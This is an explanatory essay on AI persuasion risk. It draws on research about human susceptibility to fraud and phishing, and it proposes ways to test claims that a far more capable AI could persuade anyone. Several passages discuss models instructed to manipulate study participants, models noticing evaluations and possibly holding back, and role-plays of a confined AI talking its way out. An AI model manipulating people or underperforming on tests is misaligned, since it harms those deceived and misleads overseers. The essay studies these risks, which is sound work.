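| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 95% | 20% | 19% |

The middle group is most at risk, because these readers understand the pitch but don't see what is wrong with it. With a simpler message, such as "your account is locked, click here", the low group is no longer protected by failing to understand. If 95% of each group understood the message and each group's chance of yielding stayed the same, 86% of the low group would fall for it, compared with 57% of the middle group and 19% of the high group.

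An AI that explains a complicated pitch at each reader's level could have the same effect as simplifying it. The high group's advantage also depends on the pitch having a flaw they can find. If a superhuman persuader could build a false argument with a mistake no human would find, clever readers would accept it as often as anyone else. They might even be the easiest to persuade, since they would follow the argument best.

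Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's idea in 1992 by pooling earlier experiments. People with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, as the idea predicted. But less intelligent participants were easier to influence than more intelligent ones, with no peak in the middle. Perhaps most of the messages were easy to follow, so the result depended on how readily people yielded.

This is the best evidence that intelligence itself offers some protection. But it shows only an average tendency, and being hard to influence isn't the same as being hard to fool, since someone who never changes his mind resists good advice as well as fraud.

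A 2024 meta-analysis led by Mubashir Sultan combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. It measured how well people told true headlines from false ones separately from how inclined they were to believe headlines in general. People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true from false, but people with more education were not. Tests of analytical thinking typically use trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, so they partly measure whether someone stops to check, and being clever may help little if a person doesn't.

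Intelligence also helps only slightly with reading other people. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) pooled 38 samples with 2,988 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and accuracy in judging others. If that correlation held at the extremes, we would expect the mathematician who is four standard deviations above average in intelligence to be only 0.76 standard deviations above average at judging others, or in about the top 22%. She also can't see a face or hear a voice when an AI types its messages.

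### Fooled outside their field

Practice in one field rarely improves performance in a distant one, so we shouldn't expect a chess master to be unusually good at spotting fraud. Little research has tested this directly. In one well-known case, the physicist Peter Phillips led a laboratory for the study of psychic powers at Washington University in St. Louis from 1979. The conjuror James Randi sent two teenage magicians to pose as psychics, and they impressed the researchers with simple tricks. When Phillips tightened his procedures, partly on Randi's advice, most of their apparent powers disappeared.

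This is a single case, but a plausible reason for it is that physicists are used to studying things that don't try to deceive them. Randi knew much more about cheating than Phillips did, even though he knew less physics.

The best evidence from larger groups of people concerns victims of investment fraud. A 2006 study for the education foundation of NASD, then the self-regulator for American brokers, found that victims tended to be better educated and richer than non-victims. They also scored higher on financial literacy, which is more relevant to investment fraud than a physics degree would be.

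It would be a mistake to conclude that knowledge makes people easier to cheat. Swindlers look for people with money to invest, and those people tend to be better educated. Suppose a town has 3,000 graduates and 7,000 other adults, with these invented figures:

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Hear the pitch | 1,200 | 700 |
| Share of those who invest | 5% | 8% |
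| Victims | 60 | 56 |

Graduates make up 30% of the town but 52% of the victims because they are more likely to hear the pitch, even though those who hear it are less likely to fall for it. A 2020 survey of investment fraud victims by Marguerite DeLiema and colleagues fits this explanation. The victims traded more often than other investors and were more likely to have bought investments after unsolicited calls or emails.

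In another 2020 study, Christian Engels and colleagues looked instead at who detects fraud. People whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to detect it. So financial knowledge seems to protect people a little, while having money and looking for investments exposes them to more fraud attempts. Neither result is much evidence about someone whose expertise is in medicine or mathematics.

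### Experts on their own ground

Experts have an advantage within their own field. A tax lawyer can check a claim about tax law against what she knows, so she doesn't have to trust whoever is making it. But many decisions involve judgements that facts can't settle, and experts can be surprisingly easy to sway on those.

In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in an invented case. Each participant first rolled a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9, then considered whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months. Those who rolled 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 gave about five. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this shift in people's estimates towards a number they have just considered. Across the team's three experiments, greater experience did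 not reduce the effect.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found something similar among philosophers. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, they asked professional philosophers and other academics about moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics' answers. In the later study, neither a delay for reflection nor expertise on those specific dilemmas reduced the effect.

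A persuader could exploit these weaknesses, since persuaders often choose the first number and the order of the arguments. But the weaknesses don't make experts helpless. The dice moved the sentences by only about three months, in a shoplifting case with no single correct answer. Neither experiment included a persuader who argued back, or an expert who had reason to suspect that someone was trying to persuade them.

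Drug companies' sales visits to doctors are a more realistic test. A 2016 study of nearly 280,000 American doctors by Colette DeJong and colleagues found that those who had received even one meal from the maker of a brand-name drug prescribed that drug more often than other doctors did. Companies may prefer to feed doctors who already like their products, so the meals and sales talk may not explain all of the difference. But companies keep paying for the meals and visits, presumably because they think doctors can be persuaded about medicine.

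### Issue knowledge and the AI's lead

Hackenburg and colleagues' expert trials are more direct evidence about AI. In their first two experiments, which compared AI systems with laypeople and debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among targets who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Of the 14 target characteristics tested, only knowledge of the issue and initial opinion made a detectable difference to the lead.

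It is tempting to read this as evidence that knowledge protects people from AI. But the lead is the AI's effect minus the human persuaders' effect, and it can shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with resistance to the AI. Suppose, to take invented effects, that the AI moves less knowledgeable targets by 15 points and human persuaders move them by 8. A lead of 5.4 among the more knowledgeable could then arise in several ways:

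| Targets | Moved by AI | Moved by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge | 15.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| More knowledge, and harder for anyone to persuade | 11.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| More knowledge, but no harder for the AI to persuade | 15.0 | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| More knowledge, and easier for anyone to persuade | 17.0 | 11.6 | 5.4 |

We can't tell from the lead alone which row is right, though the second, in which knowledge reduces both effects by the same 23%, seems the most natural to me. To find out, we need the AI's effect compared with the control conversation for each group. Even the more knowledgeable targets were members of the public rather than specialists. A constitutional lawyer arguing about the monarchy might respond differently from someone who has read a lot about it.

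Ordinary knowledge may offer little protection, since targets in these trials could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with targets' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Knowledge can protect someone from a false claim only if they know enough to recognise it as false, or to look it up.

### Knowing the tricks

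Knowing about persuasion might protect people when knowing the subject isn't enough. The simplest form of this knowledge is a warning that someone is about to try to persuade them. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combines studies of such warnings and explains why they can either strengthen or weaken resistance. People who want to protect an existing opinion may prepare objections, but those who expect to lose the argument may move towards the other side before hearing it, because agreeing in advance feels better than giving in.

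Labeling a message as AI-written is also a kind of warning, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Readers learn from the label who wrote the message, but not what is wrong with it.

More specific lessons can work better. In 2002, Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements with a real authority, such as an expert on the product, from those with a model in a suit posing as one. The students then found the dishonest advertisements less convincing and the honest ones more so. They had become better at choosing whom to believe, rather than more suspicious of all advertisements. The effect extended to advertisements they hadn't seen in the lesson and lasted beyond the laboratory.

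Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in 2006 and found that people correctly sorted truths from lies 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Police officers, judges and others whose work involves detecting lies did no better. Most of these judgements relied on how someone looked and sounded, so we can't infer much from them about experts who can check a story against records.

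Knowing how scams work did not stop the security specialist Troy Hunt from falling for one. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, and talks about scams every week on the radio. His own mailing list was stolen in March 2025, according to the service's entry *Troy Hunt's Mailchimp List Data Breach*. In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, Hunt writes that he had just woken up in London, badly jet-lagged, to an email that made him think he would no longer be able to send his newsletter. He followed the link and entered his password, then the one-time code meant to protect his account. Within moments, the attacker's software had logged in and exported about 16,000 subscriber records.

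Hunt had recognised countless similar emails before. His password manager would have filled in his password on the real site, but it didn't on the fake one. He ignored this clue because legitimate companies often move their login pages to new addresses, where the password manager doesn't fill in the password either. The day before, he had spent a couple of hours with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussing how to promote a login method that resists phishing.

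Hunt sees no sign that the attacker targeted him in particular or knew he was tired. We can't tell from this one case how often security experts fall for such emails, but it does show that recognising nearly all of them may not be enough. An expert who recognises 99.9% of phishing emails has a 63% chance of missing at least one if he receives 1,000.

### What phishing training achieves

Large employers often send staff harmless phishing emails and show some advice to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors and nurses, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. The study randomly assigned the staff to five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page, which was either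 fixed or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

Across all ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. A notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of the staff who received it, and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An attacker who sent the second email instead of the first would raise the click rate by 29 points, about 17 times the difference between the trained and control groups.

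One explanation is that few people took the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than a quarter ended with the lesson formally completed. People who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's annual course is compulsory, yet employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had finished it more than a year earlier.

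*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with about 14,000 company employees, had an even worse result. In the group that received the voluntary training, 801 people fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group that didn't. One possible reason is that clicking had no bad consequences and led to a friendly page from the employer, which may have made people feel that somebody else was handling the danger. According to Ho and colleagues, a later, smaller trial by the same team found a small benefit, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked equally well, so the training may have helped by reminding people of the threat.

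The hospital trial also offers evidence on whether some people are gullible or everyone has weak moments. Only 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, regardless of whether they had clicked before, about 65% would have clicked by then. The actual share was lower, so clicks were somewhat concentrated among certain people, though most staff clicked at least once.

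Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied this concentration among 19,341 university faculty and staff, who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails each between 2016 and 2020. They clicked on 12.5% of the emails, almost the same as the average rate at the hospital. Where an email led to a fake login page, only about 3% entered their details. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. The click itself, together with the training it triggered, raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

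Some of the university's training pages seem to have worked better than others. Pages that explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the tendency to click again. But unlike the hospital, the researchers didn't assign these pages at random, and each page came with a different email, so the comparison is weaker.

Both workforces included many people with advanced training in medicine or an academic subject, which shows that a workplace full of experts in other fields can still have many people who click. The averages also include clerical and technical staff, so we can't use them to compare professors or surgeons with everyone else.

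### Rules that work when judgement fails

Hunt thinks a passkey or a physical security key would have protected him. Each holds a separate secret for each website and uses it only at that site's true address. Hunt was on a convincing copy at another address, so the key would not have worked there even if he was completely fooled. He could read the one-time code, however, and type it anywhere. Mailchimp, the newsletter service, didn't offer the safer method.

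Figures Google published in 2019 support this. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks on its accounts but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. No user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Google sells such keys, but the way they work is an independent reason to expect this result.

A key protects only the login. A swindler can still ask the victim to send him the mailing list, or ask someone else to let him in. Security researchers think Scattered Spider was probably behind the phishing email Hunt received, and that group is known for phoning help desks and persuading staff to reset passwords.

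Rules about people can cover more situations, but they depend on someone following them. Barrington repeats the usual advice to hang up, call back on a number you already know, and agree on a code word with your family. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that these steps work. A 2024 case suggests why it matters that you already know the number. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, was suspicious of an email asking for a secret payment. He then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all AI-generated fakes, and sent about $25 million. He had looked for confirmation, but the swindlers controlled the call that provided it.

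Requiring a second approver has a similar weakness. If two managers would each approve a fraudulent request 10% of the time, both will approve it 1% of the time when they judge it independently. But if the second assumes that the first has checked it, and so agrees half the time, both will approve it 5% of the time. The rule still helps in that case, but it halves fraudulent approvals instead of cutting them by 90%. The case for the rule rests more on such arithmetic and long practice in banks than on trials like the hospital's.

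Of the five protections, procedures enforced by a machine have the best evidence, because a person who has a weak moment then has nothing useful to give away. Knowing the subject helps when it lets someone check a claim. Specific lessons about dishonest tactics can also help, although the usual workplace training barely does. General intelligence seems to make people somewhat harder to influence. There is no good evidence that expertise in an unrelated field protects anyone.

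### "I am too clever to be fooled"

Few people think of themselves as easy to persuade. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% said that drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected. At least some must have misjudged themselves or their colleagues. Intelligence doesn't prevent this way of thinking either. Richard West and colleagues reported in 2012 that people with higher scores on cognitive tests were no less likely to see others as more biased than themselves, and were sometimes slightly more likely to.

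This confidence can be a weakness. In the last of Sagarin's experiments with advertisements, students resisted best after the researchers had shown them that a dishonest advertisement had just fooled them personally. People who think a lesson is meant for others have little reason to use it. A clever person can therefore expect slightly better odds than average against an ordinary persuader, but not immunity, and still needs to call back even when the caller seems genuine.

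The experts in these experiments made mistakes, often small ones, but they didn't do whatever a persuader wanted. The results therefore don't establish that experts would be helpless against a far more capable AI. At the San Diego hospital, 44% of the staff never clicked on any of the emails. But they received about eight generic emails, roughly one a month, so we can't tell how many would have resisted a persuader who studied them and kept trying.

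## How can claims about a far more capable system be tested?

No AI system 100 times as capable as today's best exists yet, so researchers have to extrapolate from stand-ins, such as a weaker persuader, a smaller request or a volunteer who has agreed to listen. Engineers routinely predict how a full-size bridge will behave by testing a small model in a wind tunnel, which works because they know how the forces change with size. But nobody knows how persuasion changes with capability, so a good test either shortens the extrapolation or shows how wrong it could be.

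### From a slogan to a prediction

"It will be 100 times smarter, so it could talk anyone into anything" can't fail a test. Whenever somebody refuses, a defender can answer that the system wasn't smart enough yet or needed more time. A testable version has to name a measure of capability, a request and its cost to the target, a population, a time limit and a compliance rate:

| | Slogan | Testable version |
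|---|---|---|
| Capability | "100 times smarter" | A 50% time horizon of 533 hours, 100 times that of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Request and cost | "Anything" | Send the staff records to a stranger, at the risk of losing one's job |
| Population | "Anyone" | Payroll clerks at British companies, chosen at random |
| Time limit | None | 30 days of typed messages |
| Compliance rate | 100%, by implication | At least 90% |

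The figures are only an example, but two people who disagree could bet on them. They would also have to agree on what the system may use besides words, since getting the records by paying the clerk £1 million wouldn't show that it is persuasive. And they would need to compare the system with people. If skilled human swindlers could get the records from 85% of the clerks in 30 days, an AI that got them from 90% would be only slightly better.

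Nobody could settle this bet today, even if the system existed, because METR's tasks are too short to confirm a horizon of 533 hours. But systems with two and four times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 will come before one with 100 times. Anyone who predicts 90% compliance at 100 times should be able to say roughly what to expect at four times. If they expect no change until just before 100 times, no earlier system can test the claim.

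### Two curves through three points

Suppose a team has tested three AI systems, at levels 1, 2 and 3 on some scale of capability, and found that they moved opinion by 8, 12 and 14 points. (These data are invented.) The gains are shrinking, from 4 points to 2. One explanation is that persuasion has a ceiling of 16 points and that each level covers half of the remaining distance:

effect = 16 − 16 × (½)^level

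Another is that there is no ceiling nearby, and that each doubling of the level adds 4 points:

effect = 8 + 4 × log₂(level)

| Level | With a ceiling | Logarithmic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 34.6 | 18.6 |

Both curves fit the three measurements to within 0.4 points. At level 100, one predicts a system barely more persuasive than the best of the three, and the other predicts a system more than twice as persuasive.

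Real trials can't tell such curves apart. In Hackenburg and colleagues' expert trials, which had around 1,000 conversations per human group, the margin of error on the AI's lead over each group was about 1.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations, so reducing it to 0.34 points, the gap between the curves at level 3, would take about 20 times as many. Even that might not be enough. The logarithmic curve in the table passes exactly through the first two points, but the one that best fits all three misses each by less than 0.15 points. Detecting a difference that small would take at least 100 times as many conversations as the original trials had.

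More data on the same three systems would therefore be a poor use of effort. An ordinary trial of a level-8 system would be more informative, because the two predictions for it are 4 points apart. Researchers could record both predictions now and test them once such a system exists. The result would still only show which of these two curves fits better. Persuasion might level off by level 8 and start rising again at level 20, for example if systems at that level found an approach that no earlier one had.

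The prediction also depends on the numbers used to label the systems' capability. Suppose another test of capability put the third system at 2.5 instead of 3. With the same persuasion data, the three points would then lie on a straight line, effect = 4 + 4 × level, which at level 100 predicts a shift of 404 points on a scale that ends at 100. If the capability scale records only the order of the systems, neither set of labels is more correct than the other, so the shape of the curve depends partly on which set is chosen.

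Some predictions depend only on how the systems rank in ability, so relabelling the systems with different numbers in the same order doesn't affect them. One is that the next system that beats this one at mathematics and programming will also persuade more people. Another is that persuasion has a ceiling. Relabelling can change how quickly the curve approaches 16 points, but it can't lift the curve above 16. Three data points can't show whether there is a ceiling.

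### What 300 successes can show

Now imagine a trial in which an AI asks 300 people for something costly and all 300 comply. That would be astonishing, but it wouldn't show that the AI can persuade anyone. If 1% of the population would refuse, the chance of picking 300 people at random without including a single refuser is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, then, up to 1% of people may still resist. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*.

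In a country of 60 million adults, 1% is 600,000 people. To show that no more than one person in a million would resist, the AI would have to succeed with 3 million people in a row, and up to 60 adults in the country might still refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues' trials had 6,923 targets. If every one of them had given in, which was far from the case, the same calculation would still allow for about 26,000 refusers in that country.

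The rule also assumes a random sample. People who ignore messages from strangers don't sign up for experiments about conversation, so recruiting more volunteers doesn't add them to the sample.

The same arithmetic applies to sceptics' conclusions. If an AI asks 300 payroll clerks for the staff records and none complies, up to 1% of clerks might still do so, and a company with 500 clerks could have five who would. But a single refusal refutes the claim that a system can persuade anyone under stated conditions, while proving it would require testing the whole population.

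### Comparing a model with its predecessor

The most direct way to study the effect of capability is to give an older and a newer model the same task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of this kind with 610 people in Britain. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative methods it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers then measured whether people had changed their views, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

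Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the flashcards on most measures of persuasion, but the study found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro did show a large gain in cybersecurity, where it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for older models.

This is not evidence of a ceiling, because a study with 610 people would probably miss a small gain. Only 421 of the participants talked to a chatbot. If they had been split equally between two models, the margin of error on the difference in a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing the petition, could have been about 10 percentage points either way. In the 2025 study of British adults, ten times the computing power added just 1.6 points to a model's effect on opinion.

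A more informative comparison would hold every model to the same message length and speed, since a newer model might otherwise win only because it writes more. Under such limits, the AI in the expert trials only tied with the coached debaters. If the next few generations beat the debaters under those limits, their advantage would have to come from choosing better words, which is closer to what people mean by superpersuasion.

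A newer model may also score no better because it refuses the task. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measured only whether models attempt harmful persuasion, and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on plainly harmful topics. Developers can avoid such refusals by testing a model before they add its safeguards, as xAI did for the capability tests in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

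A model that notices the test is harder to deal with. In xAI's separate behaviour audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI points out that a model could notice without mentioning it. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that this awareness is much higher in Google's newest model and that its effect on the results is unclear. A low score is weaker evidence if the system might have held back, and a very capable system would presumably be better at recognising a test.

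### Extrapolating one step at a time

A far more capable system can't be tested before it exists, so Google DeepMind extrapolates only a short way from current models. The company defines a critical level of capability for each serious risk, then sets an alert threshold below it. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This method doesn't require predicting what a system 100 times as capable would do. It does assume that progress is fairly smooth, and the company says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

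The weak point in testing for manipulation is the definition of the critical level. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. The definition sets no compliance rate, loss to the target or time limit, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had reached the level. The report on Gemini 3 Pro states that the results were not near the alert threshold, but its account of the study gives no number for that threshold. In March 2026, Google DeepMind still described the critical level for manipulation as exploratory.

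### Other requests, other countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same company, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to a model instructed to manipulate them towards that side, and a third talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive.

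Everyone could then use a small bonus to act on their view. In the finance studies, for instance, they could keep about £1 or stake it on the investment strategy they had just chosen. People in those studies who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake their bonus than those who had read the cards. In the policy and health studies, the AI made no detectable difference to what people did with their bonus.

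Health was the exception. There, people who talked to the model when it had not been told to manipulate them were less likely to become surer of their initial view than people who read the cards. An AI's measured effect always depends on what researchers compare it with, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, may have been unusually convincing.

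Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so we can't assume that a compliance rate measured among British volunteers holds elsewhere, let alone for "anyone".

Counting the manipulative remarks in a transcript, such as appeals to fear or guilt, is a poor way to measure whether people give in. It is a popular shortcut, and having a program do it costs much less than recruiting 10,000 people. In the policy studies, the model made such remarks in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% otherwise. But it was often no more successful with the instructions, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views.

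### AI models as targets

The persuader and the target can both be AI models. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which has an imaginary $100. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 got some payment in 57% of conversations, more often than the other models it tested. Another OpenAI system obtained a larger share of the money, so the ranking depends on whether we count payments or dollars.

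xAI uses another OpenAI game, MakeMeSay, in which the persuader has to get its target to say a secret word without saying the word itself. It loses if the target guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4 won 13% of its games and the newer Grok 4.20 won 8%, against a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. xAI doesn't give the number of games. With 100 for each model, the difference could easily be chance.

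The company concluded that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion because it did poorly at a word game that involves tricking a small chatbot. The game is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, in which the AI systems together were more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters.

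Games between models are more useful for studying the capability gap, the difference in ability between persuader and target. Researchers can't vary this gap much among people, but they can make it enormous between AI models. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is about 91 times GPT-4's, so a team with access to both could already test a persuader nearly "100 times" as capable as its target, at least on that measure. The team could tell GPT-4 to protect a file and have Claude try to talk it into handing the file over. If Claude failed, a huge gap clearly wouldn't be enough to guarantee persuasion. If Claude always succeeded, the worry that a far more capable AI could persuade people would become more serious.

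A team could pair every model in a series with every other to see whether the success rate of persuasion keeps rising as the gap in capability widens. It could also restart the same target model a million times and try a different message each time, which is impossible with a person. If the target refused every message, that would be some evidence that resistance can be close to complete.

Results from tests on language models might not carry over to people. A language model can't leave the conversation or ask a colleague for advice, and developers have trained it to be helpful to users. Odd strings of text that would only puzzle a person may sway it. The system doing the persuading may also behave differently in simulations. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro made more manipulative remarks to simulated users than to real ones.

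AI targets may also help researchers build persuasion tests that are too hard for any existing system but known to be solvable. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test can include such questions because he starts from the rule and so knows that a solution exists. Researchers can't do this with people, so if every persuader fails with a clerk, they can't tell whether persuading him is hard or impossible. But they could train an AI target to release a file under one condition that only they know, and make the condition harder to find each time. The test could then be made hard enough for systems far beyond today's, although it would measure how well a persuader searches rather than how well it understands people.

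### Raising the stakes

Although the donation trial capped gifts at £1, its results suggest why higher stakes matter. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers, but it raised the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence. Much of its lead probably came from people who would have given something anyway. Larger gifts from those people aren't evidence that the AI can win over people who would refuse a canvasser.

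A better trial would ask for different amounts and compare two generations of model. The important question is where the newer one improves, as these invented compliance rates show:

| Amount requested | Older model | Newer model A | Newer model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 60% | 75% | 62% |
| £100 | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| £1,000 | 2% | 2% | 15% |

In a trial that stopped at £1, model A would rank as the more persuasive of the two newer models, even though model B is more concerning.

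Researchers could give each participant £1,000 at the start and let them keep whatever the AI didn't talk them out of. With 300 participants, that would cost up to £300,000, which a large AI company could afford. People part with a windfall more easily than with savings, so the compliance rates would probably be too high, but the difference between two models might still be informative.

To test whether an AI can talk someone into handing over data, an employer could plant a file of invented staff records and let the AI try to get it from the clerk who looks after it. The clerk would think the records were real, but nobody's privacy would be at risk. Phishing tests at hospitals and universities are a precedent. But the clerk would not have agreed to be deceived and could suffer if his manager learned that he gave in. An ethics committee would probably insist that the employer never see individual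 results.

### Longer contact and repeat refusals

How much an AI could achieve over a year is even less certain than how much it could achieve with a better argument. Among people who answered the follow-up survey in the expert trials, the AI's effect was 12.9 points immediately after the conversation and 1.9 points later, typically after ten months. Suppose an AI talks to the same person every month and each conversation adds another 12.9 points. What happens next depends on how fast the effects fade:

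- If they fade at the steady rate that turns 12.9 into 1.9 over ten months, about 83% survives each month, and the total builds up to about 74 points.
- If only 40% survives each month, as in the first month after the 2025 study's conversations with GPT-4o, the total levels off at about 21.5 points.
- If conversations after the first add nothing new, the effect never exceeds 12.9 points.

These assumptions are all crude, but their answers differ by a factor of almost six. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over paid human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests that people may become more resistant with repetition. We would learn more from a few months of regular conversations with a few hundred volunteers than from another single-conversation trial with thousands.

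Repeated contact also lets researchers study people who refused, who matter most for any claim that an AI could persuade "anyone". Suppose 500 people turn down a request from an older model. A year later, a newer model asks half of them again, and the older model asks the other half. If 20% of each group agree, the new model has no advantage, and those people were probably just more receptive that day. If 20% agree with the older model and 60% with the new one, the new model is persuading people the older one could not. Without the group asked again by the older model, researchers might mistake ordinary changes of mood for progress in AI.

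### What researchers may not do

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used small bonuses and fictional funds, charities and supplements. After each study, participants watched a video that explained the deception and had to pass a quiz about it. The precautions also made the studies less realistic. Participants in the policy studies had to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the charity was made up. This removed one of the best defences people have outside an experiment, which is to look up an unknown charity.

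Consent creates a similar difficulty. To agree to the test, participants must know that an AI will try to talk them out of money, which gives them a warning that victims of fraud don't get.

Publishing the results can also be risky. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the expert trials, doesn't allow most of the transcripts to be shared with third parties, partly because conversations labelled with how much each one changed someone's mind could help train more persuasive systems. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples and data that outsiders can use to check the statistics.

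Since 2002, enthusiasts have held informal role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The results cannot be used to estimate a success rate because the players selected themselves and most transcripts are unpublished.

No ethical trial will show an AI talking hundreds of people out of their life savings, so the lack of such a trial is no evidence that an AI couldn't do it. The danger of testing the claim is also no reason to treat it as established.

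### Results that would count

Several feasible tests would give different results depending on whether persuasive ability can grow far beyond the human level or is already close to a limit:

| Test | Evidence for superpersuasion | Evidence for a nearby limit |
|---|---|---|
| New models write as briefly and slowly as human experts | Each generation beats the experts by more | They keep tying with the experts |
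| Requests become more costly | Newer models gain most on costly requests | Newer models gain only on cheap ones |
| Old and new models approach people who refused before | The new model wins over many more of them | Both win over about the same number |
| Conversations continue for months | Effects add up | Targets become more resistant |
| The gap between AI persuaders and AI targets widens | Success approaches 100% | Success levels off well below 100% |

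The first three tests would be the strongest evidence, because they use human targets and make it hard to win through volume or easy requests. A single result could be a fluke, but the same result across three or four generations of models would be hard to dismiss as one. The test with AI targets should count for less until someone has shown that it predicts results with people.

A specific forecast can be proved wrong sooner. If a sceptic says that no AI will ever shift opinion by more than 16 points in one conversation, a well-run trial that finds a 20-point effect would refute it. If a believer says that some system will get the records from every clerk within 30 days, the forecast fails if even one clerk has not handed them over by then.
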